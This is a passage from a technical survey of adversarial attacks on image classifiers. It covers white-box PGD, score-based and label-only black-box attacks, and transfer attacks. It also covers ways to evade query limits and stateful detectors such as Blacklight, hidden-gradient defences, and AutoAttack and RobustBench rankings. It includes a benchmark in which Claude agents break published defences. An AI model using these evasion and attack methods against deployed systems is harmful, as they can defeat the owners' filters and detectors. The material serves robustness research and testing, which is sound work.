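The researchers also tried a simple defence. They rounded every pixel in the PGD images for ε = 0.15 to one of 16 brightness levels before giving the images to the network. Accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. The gain was also 14 to 15 points with the other random starts, so it wasn't due to one lucky start.

The rounding may have only reduced the perturbation by a ninth. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, they are 0.067 apart, so a black pixel that the attack raised to 0.15 is rounded down to 0.133. Linear interpolation between the PGD results at 0.10 and 0.15 gives an accuracy of about 47% for a budget of 0.133, which is very close to what the defence achieved. The team tested the defence only at 0.15. At a budget of 0.20, which is exactly three levels, rounding would not reduce the change to a black pixel, and at 0.17 it would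 increase the change to 0.20 and help the attacker.

The more general problem is that the attack ignored the defence, since the researchers computed the perturbations for the network alone and added the rounding afterwards. An attacker who expects rounding would attack the network and the rounding together, and could exploit the boundaries between levels. For example, a grey pixel at 0.49 rounds to 0.467 and one at 0.51 rounds to 0.533, so rounding turns a change of 0.02 into a change of 0.067.

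Plain PGD would struggle against the rounding defence, because rounded brightness changes only in steps. Between steps the gradient is zero, which gives the attack no direction and could make the defence look stronger than it is. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which applies the rounding on the forward pass but ignores it when computing the gradient. Hummel and colleagues didn't try this, and they present the defence as an illustration, not as evidence of strong protection. The network with rounding has a robust accuracy of at most 46.56%, and nobody has measured how much lower it might be.

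Belousov and colleagues show how much the choice of attack can affect a defence's test results. They tested a related defence that reduces each colour to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, as in old newspaper pictures. The model was the smallest version of DINOv2, which turns photographs into lists of numbers for other programs to use. It is a vision transformer, meaning that it cuts an image into patches and computes how they relate to one another. With a classifier on top and no defence, it labelled 94.89% of photographs from the Pascal VOC collection correctly, but 0.00% after 50 steps of PGD at ε = 3/255. With the defence set to four levels, accuracy was 84.80% under the same attack, 55.44% under an attack designed to survive image processing in general, and 45.87% when the attacker also imitated the rounding.

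With a blur added after the rounding, accuracy fell only from 77.72% to 75.62% when the attacker took the defence into account. This does not establish that the blur solves the problem, because the attack, as the paper describes it, imitated the rounding but not the blur, even though a blur has a usable gradient. Some versions of the attack were also very weak. When the attack imitated the rounding at every step, even the undefended model kept 91.61% accuracy, compared with 0.39% under the ordinary version. The researchers partly compensate by reporting the worst result from ten settings, but the blur still needs to be tested against an attack aimed at it.

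### A modern encoder on ImageNet

In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran white-box attacks on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. CLIP converts a photograph and a set of captions such as "This is a photo of a fox" into lists of numbers, and the caption that best matches the photograph supplies the label. The matches yield a probability for each class, so PGD works on CLIP just as it does on a digit classifier.

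The version they attacked, ViT-B/32, is a vision transformer that correctly labelled 59.13% of ImageNet's test photographs, choosing among 1,000 classes. After 20 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255, it labelled 1.48% correctly, and AutoAttack reduced that to 0.00%. This ε allows each value in an image file to change by only one of its 255 steps, and is 38 times smaller than the 0.15 at which the Minot State network still got a third of its digits right. The larger number of inputs probably explains part of the difference because, by the linear argument, small changes add up over 150,528 values instead of 784.

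Results varied more across fourteen other image datasets. On STL-10, which has only ten classes, accuracy fell from 97.17% to 38.50% under PGD and to 16.23% under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 22 points.

CLIP is not unusually vulnerable. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) used PGD on two standard ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell from 80.00% to 5.12% for a vision transformer and from 80.10% to 9.67% for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. They list the budget as 2/255, but the image distortion they report is too large for that, so the real budget may have been higher. *In Transformer We Trust?* also concludes from earlier work that strong white-box attacks bring the accuracy of both kinds of network close to zero.

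Adversarial training can prevent this collapse at this scale. Dong and colleagues trained a version of CLIP on adversarial examples, and it kept 47.81% accuracy on ImageNet under the same PGD attack. But its average accuracy over all 15 collections fell from 44.34% at 1/255 to 9.92% at 4/255. Networks trained against 4/255 attacks resist them much better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists one, ConvNeXt-L, with 78.8% accuracy on clean images and 61.7% after 100 steps of PGD at 4/255.

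### From the worst case to an outsider

Someone with the model's weights can do anything an outsider can, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as damaging as the best black-box attack. Testers therefore treat white-box results as an estimate of the worst case. But a particular white-box attack can fail where a black-box attack might succeed. Flat gradients stalled some of Biggio and colleagues' early attacks on neural networks, and an outsider who ignored gradients might have succeeded in those cases.

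White-box success rates are also a poor guide to how often an attacker without access to the model would succeed. Awad and colleagues built adversarial examples on one set of ImageNet models and tested them on others without querying the targets. When both sets were ordinary models and the budget was 16/255, the targets still labelled 32.88% of the altered photographs correctly on average. With full access to CLIP, Dong and colleagues cut its accuracy to 1.48% using a sixteenth of that budget. The comparison is rough because the models and attacks differ, but access to the weights clearly made the attack far easier.

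An attacker with partial access to a model can do nearly as well as one with full access. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) examines detectors of AI-generated images that rely on public encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. An attack that used knowledge of the encoder, without full access to the detector, succeeded about as often as white-box PGD. Many organisations build classifiers this way, adding a small layer of their own to a model that anyone can download, which makes attacks about as effective as white-box ones a more realistic threat to them.

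These experiments also assume that the attacker sets the exact pixel values that reach the model. In practice, a website may compress or resize an upload first, which can weaken an attack that wasn't designed to survive such processing. When Belousov and colleagues applied JPEG compression to their PGD images, DINOv2's accuracy rose from 0.00% to 52.69%. Mirroring the images raised it to 31.45%. Against the attack designed to survive processing, accuracy was only 2.75% with compression and 1.18% with mirroring.

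An organisation that holds its own model's weights can run a basic white-box test quickly. Inkawhich's tutorial, which attacks 10,000 digits at six perturbation budgets, ran in about two and a half minutes. An organisation that rents a classifier through an endpoint usually can't run this test, because it sees only the model's outputs.

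## Experiments using only the model's answers

Without the weights, an outsider or a hosted lab has to work from the model's answers. Each request counts as one query. Queries take time and often cost money, so these experiments report how many an attack needed as well as how often it worked. The results depend heavily on whether the service returns scores or only a label.

### Trial and error with the scores

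An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by nudging one pixel value at a time and reading how the scores respond. But that would take about 150,000 queries for a single step on an ImageNet photograph. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, make random changes instead and keep the ones that help. They track the margin

*L* = *f*(*x*)<sub>*y*</sub> − max<sub>*k*≠*y*</sub> *f*(*x*)<sub>*k*</sub>

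which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The label flips when *L* drops below 0.

The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each stripe's red, green and blue values by ε. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, randomly sets the whole square to ε above or below the original values. With ε = 0.05, a value that started at 0.50 is always at 0.45 or 0.55. The attack keeps the change if the margin falls and otherwise undoes it. Each trial uses one query. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, which is 50 by 50 pixels on a 224-by-224 photograph, and shrink on a fixed schedule to 3 by 3.

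Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Against ResNet-50, the attack fooled the network on every photograph it had originally labelled correctly, with an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. Against VGG-16 the median was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the photographs. Inception v3 was the hardest of the three networks to fool, with an average of 197 queries and a failure rate of 0.3%. When the researchers altered scattered pixels with independent signs instead of uniform squares, the average for ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 401. They argue that squares work better because a square change completely fills more of a convolutional network's small square filters than any other shape of the same area.

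Square Attack, a black-box attack, has also beaten a white-box one. The researchers tested both with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0 on a digit network that its developers had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. PGD, with full access to the network and 100 random restarts, reduced its accuracy to 59.8%, while Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. PGD relies on the network's gradients, which were misleading in this case, and Square Attack doesn't use them.

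*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still describes Square Attack as very powerful, and says that the best score-based attacks need only dozens of queries. Some newer attacks search using an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. In a simplified demonstration in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), a score-based search with eight queries per step fooled the target in only 10 of 100 runs, because the generator kept pulling the sample back towards its original class. A method called ATG succeeded in all 100. The demonstration doesn't indicate how many queries an attack on a photograph would need.

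### Walking along the boundary

If the service returns only a label, small random changes to the original image usually reveal nothing. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the label typically changes only when an image is at or near the boundary between two classes. Many label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already mislabels and work back towards the original.

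For example, suppose the label of a two-pixel image flips when *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1, a rule the attacker doesn't know. The original image is (0.2, 0.2), and the attacker has found that (0.2, 1.0), at a distance of 0.80, gets a different label. The attacker tests points on the line between the two images, halving the remaining gap with each query, and soon finds the boundary at (0.2, 0.8), which reduces the distance to 0.60.

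Moving straight towards the original would restore the correct label, so the attacker has to move sideways. Swinging 10 degrees in one direction, while staying at a distance of 0.60, leads to (0.096, 0.791). The sum is 0.887, which restores the correct label, so the attacker rejects the move. Swinging 10 degrees the other way leads to (0.304, 0.791). The sum is 1.095, so the label is still wrong and the attacker can move in to a distance of about 0.52. Repeating this brings the attacker to (0.5, 0.5), the nearest point on the boundary, at a distance of 0.42.

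*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) does the same with real images, using a method called the Boundary Attack. The attack starts from random noise that the model mislabels or, in a targeted attack, from a picture of the target class. At each step it tries a random sideways move, then a small move towards the original, and keeps them only if the label stays wrong. It adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them succeed.

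The Boundary Attack's perturbations were about as small as those from gradient attacks, and on ResNet-50 they were somewhat smaller than those from the Carlini-Wagner attack. But the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image when run until it stopped improving, while Carlini-Wagner used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. The Boundary Attack needed far fewer queries to produce a change too small to notice.

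The researchers also attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to work because it left the loss with almost no gradient. FGSM failed against these networks. The Boundary Attack succeeded, with perturbations about 8% larger than for an unprotected network on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

### Estimating a direction from labels

The Boundary Attack throws its failed moves away, although a failed move also shows where the boundary is. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes. Once the attack has reached a point *x*<sub>*t*</sub> on the boundary, it sends *B* copies, each shifted by a small amount δ in a random direction *u*<sub>*b*</sub>, and computes

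(1/*B*) Σ<sub>*b*</sub> φ(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> + δ*u*<sub>*b*</sub>) *u*<sub>*b*</sub>

where φ is +1 if the copy gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the original one. The average points roughly along the gradient, that is, straight away from the region of the correct label.

In the two-pixel example, an attacker at (0.2, 0.8) might test shifts of 0.01 right, up, left and down. The first two keep the wrong label and the other two don't, so the average is (0.5, 0.5), which points in exactly the correct direction. The attack then jumps in that direction by its current distance from the original, 0.60, and lands at (0.62, 1.22), or (0.62, 1.00) after clipping to valid pixel values. A search along the line back to the original meets the boundary at (0.41, 0.59). This one round reduces the distance from 0.60 to 0.44, close to the minimum of 0.42.

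A photograph has far more directions to average over. HopSkipJump tests 100 directions in the first round and more in each later round, so 1,000 queries allow only about five rounds. Chen and colleagues measured the median distance reached on 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump, ℓ2 | HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump, ℓ∞, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
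| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 0.057 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 0.017 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 0.007 | 0.091 |

With 5,000 queries, half of the photographs needed a change of no more than 0.017, barely above the usual ImageNet test budget of 4/255. For targeted attacks, which must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, the median change was still nearly six times that budget after 20,000 queries.

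### Label-only attacks in 2026

More recent attacks save queries by ruling out most directions in advance. They move every pixel up or down by the same amount *r* and search only for the pattern of ups and downs that changes the label at the smallest *r*. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which derives its first pattern from the photograph's own mix of smooth shading and fine detail, without using any queries. On ResNet-50, this pattern reached the boundary at an average *r* of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for random noise. DPAttack then reverses the signs of whole patches at a time and keeps the changes that reduce the *r* needed to reach the boundary.

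Liu and colleagues tested it on 200 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. ADBA, which also searches for a pattern of signs, was the strongest earlier attack in their comparison.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

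The success rates in the HopSkipJump column look too low. Chen and colleagues found a median perturbation of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so the attack should succeed on more than half of the images at ε = 0.05, but Liu and colleagues report 21% for that number of queries. Different settings might explain the discrepancy. The lead over ADBA is a safer measure of progress, and it is large only below a few hundred queries.

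Targeted attacks remain much harder. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker one example image of the target class and uses the sign of each pixel's difference from the original as a starting pattern. The attack then tries many varied versions of the example, because a single pattern often fails to reach the target class at any size. On ImageNet with a DenseNet-121 network, it succeeded on 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries, and on 77.4% when the attacker had 30 example images. Both results are for ε = 0.2, or 51 of the 255 steps in an image file, a change that is probably easy to see. The untargeted version succeeded on 93.9% of images within the same number of queries at ε = 0.03.

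### Attacks built on another model

An attacker can build a transfer attack without querying the target model. They run a white-box attack such as PGD on a surrogate, which is a model they can fully inspect, and send the resulting image to the target. This can work because separately trained networks often share weaknesses.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 100 transfer attacks and compares them under common settings: 1,000 photographs, a budget of 16/255 and, for most methods, ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives the share of altered images that each network mislabelled.

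| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

The ten-step attack almost always fools the surrogate but transfers less well than the single-step attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the extra steps exploit quirks of ResNet-50 that other networks don't share. Momentum, which adds a running total of earlier gradients to each new one, reduces the problem. OPS goes much further by computing gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the input, so the final perturbation can't depend on one exact view of the image.

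A weak transfer result may therefore only mean that the tester used an old method. But newer methods aren't always better. Several later attacks did worse than the earlier VMI-FGSM when Wang and colleagues tested them all with the same settings.

These success rates are somewhat inflated. The budget is four times the usual one for ImageNet, and the rates count every mislabelled image, including any that the target would have got wrong without an attack. Against one adversarially trained network, OPS reached 60.9%, while the basic ten-step attack scored 39.7% and most of the gradient-based methods scored within a few points of that. The network's ordinary error rate probably accounts for much of these lower scores.

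Targeted attacks transfer less reliably. L2T, the best of nine methods that transform the input, made the vision transformer return the chosen label for 41.5% of images. Against the adversarially trained network, eight of the nine methods succeeded on at most 0.2% of images. The ninth, OPS, succeeded on 45.2%, although it was weaker than L2T against ordinary networks.

### Hiding the scores

A service that returns only labels gives an attacker less information than one that also returns scores. *Random Logit Scaling* puts the number of queries needed for label-only attacks in the thousands, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts it at up to tens of thousands. Those figures fit the older attacks but not DPAttack. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries with scores (median 11), and DPAttack needed 180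 with only labels (median 39). The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of images. It suggests that an untargeted attack now needs about two to four times as many queries when the scores are hidden, which hinders an attacker but doesn't stop the attack.

*Random Logit Scaling* proposes, as a compromise, multiplying the raw scores by a random factor before returning them. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the label, but it makes the margin vary at random, which misleads an attack that keeps any change that lowers the margin. The paper proposes this defense only against score-based attacks. A label-only attack should be unaffected, since the labels stay the same.

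Tests on commercial services also suggest that hiding scores offers little protection. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues attacked two models from the company Clarifai, one for recognising brands and the other celebrities, without using their scores. The attack worked, but most of the perturbations were at least about 100 times as large, in ℓ2 distance, as those for standard ImageNet networks. Most of the altered images still looked nearly identical to the originals.

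Liu and colleagues ran DPAttack on image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. At ε = 0.05 it changed the top label for 75% to 100% of the images, depending on the service, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. Some of those changes may be harmless, because a service with thousands of overlapping labels can switch from "dog" to "puppy" without being wrong.

### Limiting the number of queries

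Query counts indicate how much a rate limit helps. In 2019, Chen and colleagues noted that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours, and 5,000 HopSkipJump queries would take just under three minutes. DPAttack's average of 180 queries would take six seconds.

DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 66% of images with 100 queries, and a limit of 100 queries per customer per day would be severe for many legitimate users. A version whose settings the researchers had tuned for the best results succeeded on 20.5% of images with only five queries. An attacker can also get around a limit by opening several accounts, or stay within it by sending a finished transfer attack as a single query.

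Query limits slow attackers who want to get many images past a filter, but do little against someone who needs only one. Altering 10,000 images at 180 queries each would take almost 17 hours with a limit of 1,800 queries per minute, and 49 years for one account with a limit of 100 per day.

### Spotting suspicious sequences

Query attacks send many nearly identical images, a pattern that a defender can see. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed storing past queries and looking for such sequences. They also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to get past this kind of detection.

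A detector must have a way to compare images and a rule for whose queries to compare. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), the 2019 detector kept a separate history for each account and measured the average distance from a new query to its nearest neighbours in that history. An attacker could therefore try to evade it by spreading the queries over many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) reports that the detector ran only on small images and reset itself after each detection, so it caught only a small share of the queries in an attack.

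The Blacklight system instead keeps one history for all users. It rounds the pixel values, converts stretches of them into short codes called hashes, and flags an image that shares too many codes with an earlier one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) credits it with reducing the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%.

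Liu and colleagues largely confirmed this for standard attacks. They put Blacklight in front of a vision transformer and allowed 100 queries per image. Blacklight detected HopSkipJump, ADBA and three other attacks every time and a sixth 95% of the time, on average within 2 to 11 queries. Five of the six attacks never succeeded, and the other had a 5% success rate. DPAttack in its usual form triggered the detector on 76.5% of images, but it often finished before being detected and succeeded on 24.5%.

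The researchers then added random noise to DPAttack's perturbations so that successive queries no longer shared enough codes. Detection fell to 0% and the attack's success rate rose to 43%. They adapted only their own attack, so the other attacks might also get through with similar noise. They also kept Blacklight's settings fixed, but a defender could round the pixels more coarsely or raise an alarm after fewer matches.

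Stricter settings, however, increase false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that legitimate queries can also be very similar, so a detector that compares images one pair at a time flags some of them by mistake. Successive stills from a fixed camera, for instance, may differ by less than the steps of an attack. The paper also notes that adaptive attacks can tune their step sizes to stay just under the detector's threshold. No detector of this kind can catch a transfer attack that arrives as a single image, because there is no sequence of queries to detect.

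Training the model on adversarial examples made a much bigger difference than any of these restrictions on access. Within 5,000 queries, Yuan and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images against an ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 5.7% against an adversarially trained one. Untargeted attacks succeeded more often against adversarially trained networks. Within 1,000 queries, the better version of DPAttack fooled them on 22.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 50.5% of ImageNet photographs.

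## Benchmarks of models trained to resist attack

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the network while it is still learning. At each step, as *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes it, the developer makes adversarial examples for the current weights and trains on those instead of the original images, keeping the correct labels. The goal is

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

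The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one image within the budget. E averages this loss over the training images, and the outer minimum means that the developer looks for weights θ that keep the average low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with a few steps of PGD.

For the linear classifier of 7s and 3s, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst perturbation lowers the score of a 7 by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If ε is 0.1, a faint pixel that adds 0.03 times its weight to a typical score loses 0.1 times its weight under attack, so training pushes that weight towards 0. A strong pixel that adds 0.4 times its weight still adds 0.3 times its weight after the attack, so training keeps it. The classifier loses the many faint patterns that attackers exploit, but those patterns also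 helped it to classify unaltered images.

### The cost in computation and accuracy

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image. Five steps of PGD add five of each, so training takes about six times as much computation. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five steps on ImageNet and stopped after ten passes through the data to save time.

The best results also need far more data. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 photographs, and the network at the top of RobustBench trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. It reaches 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the 2017 network by Madry and colleagues. Its clean accuracy is also higher, at 93.68% compared with 87.14%. More data and computation can therefore improve both robust and clean accuracy.

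Most networks trained to resist attack misclassify more unaltered images than comparable networks trained conventionally. Bunzel measured the difference for 186 models, using published results for the conventionally trained networks.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to a similar ordinary network | Gap to the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 12.01 points |
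| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 7.71 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 29.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 17.88 points |

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to the training itself, since the best ordinary networks often have better designs or more data. The gap to a similar network is a fairer measure, but about half of those comparisons use a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points and the others barely change.

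In the figures that Croce and colleagues publish for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, an ordinary version classifies 76.52% of unaltered photographs correctly and a robust version 64.02%, so errors rise from about 23 to 36 per 100 photographs. Robust accuracy at 4/255, however, rises from 0% to 34.96%. An organisation that rarely faces attackers could easily lose more from the extra errors than it gains from the added robustness.

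### Defences that hid their gradients

Developers have also tried to avoid this drawback with detectors that reject suspicious images, or with filters that clean each image before classification, but many of these defences failed. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed more than 30 peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. They name hidden gradients as the most common cause of mistaken claims of robustness. A defence that hides gradients leaves the harmful perturbations in place but makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, so that PGD can't find them.

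An adaptive attack gets around this by taking the defence into account. If the defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as the brightness rounding in the Minot State experiment, the attacker can use BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which replaces the step with a smooth function on the backward pass. BPDA is a more general form of the straight-through estimator. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

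Researchers have often broken many defences in one study. Carlini and colleagues list ten defences broken in a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner, eight in a 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues, 13 in a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, and nine in a 2022 paper led by Francesco Croce. These numbers show that peer review didn't reliably catch bad tests, but they don't give a failure rate, because the researchers chose which defences to attack and may have picked ones that looked weak.

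A tester can look for hidden gradients without designing a new attack. One warning sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, as Square Attack did on the digit network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Another check is to raise the ℓ∞ budget to 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, so true accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. A higher measured accuracy means the attack is failing. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an automatic check that detected hidden gradients in 11 of 12 set-ups known to have them.

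### AI agents that attack defences

Carlini and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could do this work. An agent received a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples. They counted an attack as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on unaltered images.

To build the test, the team chose 211 papers that described a defence and had public code, but could get the code from only 46 of them running, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Those 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, and the team added 24 simplified exercises from a self-study course. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 of the research implementations but 18 of the exercises.

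The agents worked in stages, so the results show where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in a standard form and obtained gradients for 22. FGSM worked on 13 of those and PGD on 11. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the fix.

A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the exercises. Several agents together broke 37% of the defences and 87% of the exercises. These models are well over a year old, so current ones would probably do better. The success criterion is imperfect, because it would count a sound defence with 30% robust accuracy as broken, even if its developers never claimed more. In the original test, an attempt on one defence cost only $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model.

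### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence is slow, and the results are hard to compare. AutoAttack instead runs the same four attacks on every model, with no settings for the tester to choose:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
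- APGD with the DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) makes the same search with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest harmful change. It treats the nearby class boundary as flat, moves to it, and pulls the result back towards the original image.
- Square Attack is the score-based search that uses no gradients.

The DLR loss is there to counter one common form of hidden gradient. It is

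−(*f*<sub>*y*</sub> − max<sub>*i*≠*y*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>) / (*f*<sub>(1)</sub> − *f*<sub>(3)</sub>)

where *f*<sub>(1)</sub> and *f*<sub>(3)</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the DLR loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no labels and leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. The cross-entropy loss, however, becomes so small that a computer rounds it and its gradient to 0, and an attack that relies on it stops.

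The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 photographs, a network kept 58% accuracy under plain PGD, 54% after the first APGD attack and 52% after the second. The same network scores 59.53% under the full AutoAttack in the official test. The full attack is stronger, so the higher score must come from the choice of images. With 50 images, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points.

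*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports the robust accuracy of 11 robust ImageNet networks under both AutoAttack and 100 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack, which was enough to change the networks' ranking. One network led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

### How RobustBench ranks models

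RobustBench accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output every time and don't run an optimisation for each image. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often just make gradient attacks harder. They invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks. The leaderboard ranks each model by its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that any accepted attack has produced.

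The extra attacks have made the most difference for add-ons to already robust networks. The table compares four modified networks with the originals. One add-on is a neural ODE block, a layer that passes its input through a differential equation. The other, MeanSparse, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features.

| Add-on and dataset | Original network | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known |
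|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each add-on seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under an adaptive attack. Attacking the original network and transferring the images was enough to remove the ODE block's gain. RobustBench lists APGD with BPDA as the adaptive attack on MeanSparse. So even AutoAttack can overstate robustness when a defence interferes with the gradient. Bunzel used the AutoAttack scores, which is why the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data, at 75.28%, is only second on the leaderboard.

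### The latest standings

The table gives the leading entries, with ordinary networks for comparison. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so more recent methods may be better. The ImageNet and ℓ2 rows come from the project's downloadable collection, which omits a few leaderboard models.

| Dataset, norm and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
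| | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| | Swin-L, standard adversarial training | 78.92% | 59.56% |
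| | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Small differences in rank mean little. The top ImageNet entry leads the next network by 0.12 points, or six images in a test set of 5,000. *MIMIR* (2023), which describes the method behind the top entry, gives the size of the test set.

The choice of budget is also disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at that budget. But AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors. An attacker who knew about a detector would try to evade it, and Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in 2017.

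### Rankings that change with the budget

A leaderboard with a single budget can also rank models in an order that doesn't hold at other budgets. Suppose the smallest changes that make model P mislabel two images are 0.02 and 0.10, and for model Q they are 0.08 and 0.04 on the same images. At a budget of 0.03, P has a robust accuracy of 50% and Q has 100%. At 0.09, P still has 50% but Q has 0%.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested how often defences change rank as the attack budget changes. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 defences and ten ImageNet defences. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under the ℓ∞ norm, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two.

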